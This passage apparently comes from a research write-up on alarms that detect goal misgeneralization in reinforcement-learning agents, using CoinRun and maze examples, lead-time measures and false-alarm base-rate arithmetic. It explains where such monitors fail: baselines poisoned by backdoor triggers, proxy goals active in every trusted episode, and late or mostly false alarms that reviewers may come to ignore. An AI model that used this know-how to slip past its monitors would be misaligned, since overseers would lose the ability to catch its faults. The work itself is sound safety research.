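Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor's trigger. But if an agent has learned a proxy goal, the unwanted mechanism could be active in every trusted episode. An alarm that uses those episodes as its baseline for normal behaviour will not flag the proxy goal.

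Some misgeneralizing systems switch to a different mechanism, as the 18 bracket models apparently did when they fell back on a string's first symbol. An alarm would have a change to detect in those models. It might have less to detect in the maze agent, which probably also uses both its tendencies, to move towards the cheese and towards the corner, during training.

### Asking for help after passing the coin

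Simpler alarms measure how uncertain an agent is or how unfamiliar its observations are. Trinh and colleagues tested both kinds on CoinRun, with alarms that used only the original training levels. They ran their misgeneralizing agent on 1,000 shifted levels. Whenever the alarm went off, an expert agent trained on shifted levels chose the next action.

Five of these alarms measured uncertainty from the agent's outputs, for example by checking whether its most probable action had an unusually low probability. The researchers set each threshold using the training levels. With a threshold that 10% of training steps would trigger, the agent asked for help on very close to 10% of steps in the shifted levels, so the overall alarm rate gave almost no sign that the coin had moved.

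The agent's requests for help were also poorly timed. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin.

This delay can be measured as lead time:

lead time = step of the first wrong action − step of the alarm

A positive lead time means the alarm came before the first wrong move. In the corridor with the coin in cell 3, the agent that always moves right makes its first wrong move at step 1. After five moves it reaches cell 10, where the episode always ended in training, so an alarm for unfamiliar situations might first sound at step 6. The lead time would be 1 − 6 = −5. In a corridor, the mistake adds only ten steps, for going right and coming back. If the wrong action were irreversible, the alarm would come too late to prevent it.

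Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and measures how far from that point a new input lands. It did barely better than the uncertainty alarms when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better still when applied to the agent's activations, but it triggered requests for help throughout the level, and these had no apparent connection with the coin.

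All the alarms helped the agent collect more coins, but this does not show that they detected its mistake. The expert agent knew how to find the coin, so almost any help would have been useful. Asking the expert for help at random clearly beat the uncertainty alarms and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because more of them came early in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

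Any claim that an alarm works should include comparisons with random requests and with an agent that has the intended goal. If an alarm based on explanations sounds equally often for a coin-seeking agent and a coin-ignoring one on the same shifted levels, it is detecting the moved coin rather than the wrong goal.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a change in explanations can warn that an agent is misgeneralizing. In the nearest case, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the researchers found the agent's fault by reading its decision tree and did not compare explanations from before and after the shift. Suitable agents already exist for such a test. Brown and Young tested each of theirs in more than 250 shifted environments, but they used training histories to predict the agents' goals and did not study explanations or alarms.

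### How many alarms would be real?

An alarm that detects most failures can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of episodes are bad, and an alarm sounds in 90% of the bad episodes and 10% of the good ones. In 10,000 episodes, it would sound in 90 bad episodes and 990 good ones, so about 92% of the alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
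| Bad episodes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good episodes | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, if b is the share of bad episodes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·f]

The alarm is still useful for deciding which episodes to check. Checking the 1,080 episodes it flags would find 90 bad ones, compared with about 11 if the same number were chosen at random. But people who find nothing wrong in 11 out of 12 checks may start to ignore the alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% with no loss of detection.

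A false alarm can also occur at any step, so the false alarm rate may be much higher per episode than per step. If false alarms occur independently on 1% of steps, 63% of good episodes lasting 100 steps will have at least one. Successive game frames are similar, so false alarms would probably cluster and affect fewer episodes than this.

Judging episodes in batches can reduce errors, and EleutherAI found that it worked better than judging examples one at a time. But it also delays the warning. If an alarm needs explanations from 200 episodes to detect a difference, and 1% of episodes are bad, about two bad episodes will have happened by then.

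The share of bad episodes may also be much higher after a shift. If the coin moves in every level and the agent misses it half the time, the same alarm would be right 90% of the time. But failures that common would be easy to find without an alarm if somebody checked whether the agent gets the coin.

A stricter threshold may be better for rare failures. An alarm with the same rates as McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe (43% detection and 1% false alarms) would sound 142 times on the same 10,000 episodes, and 43 of those alarms (30%) would be real. Reviewers would check about three episodes for each bad one they found, instead of twelve, but the alarm would miss 57 bad episodes instead of 10.
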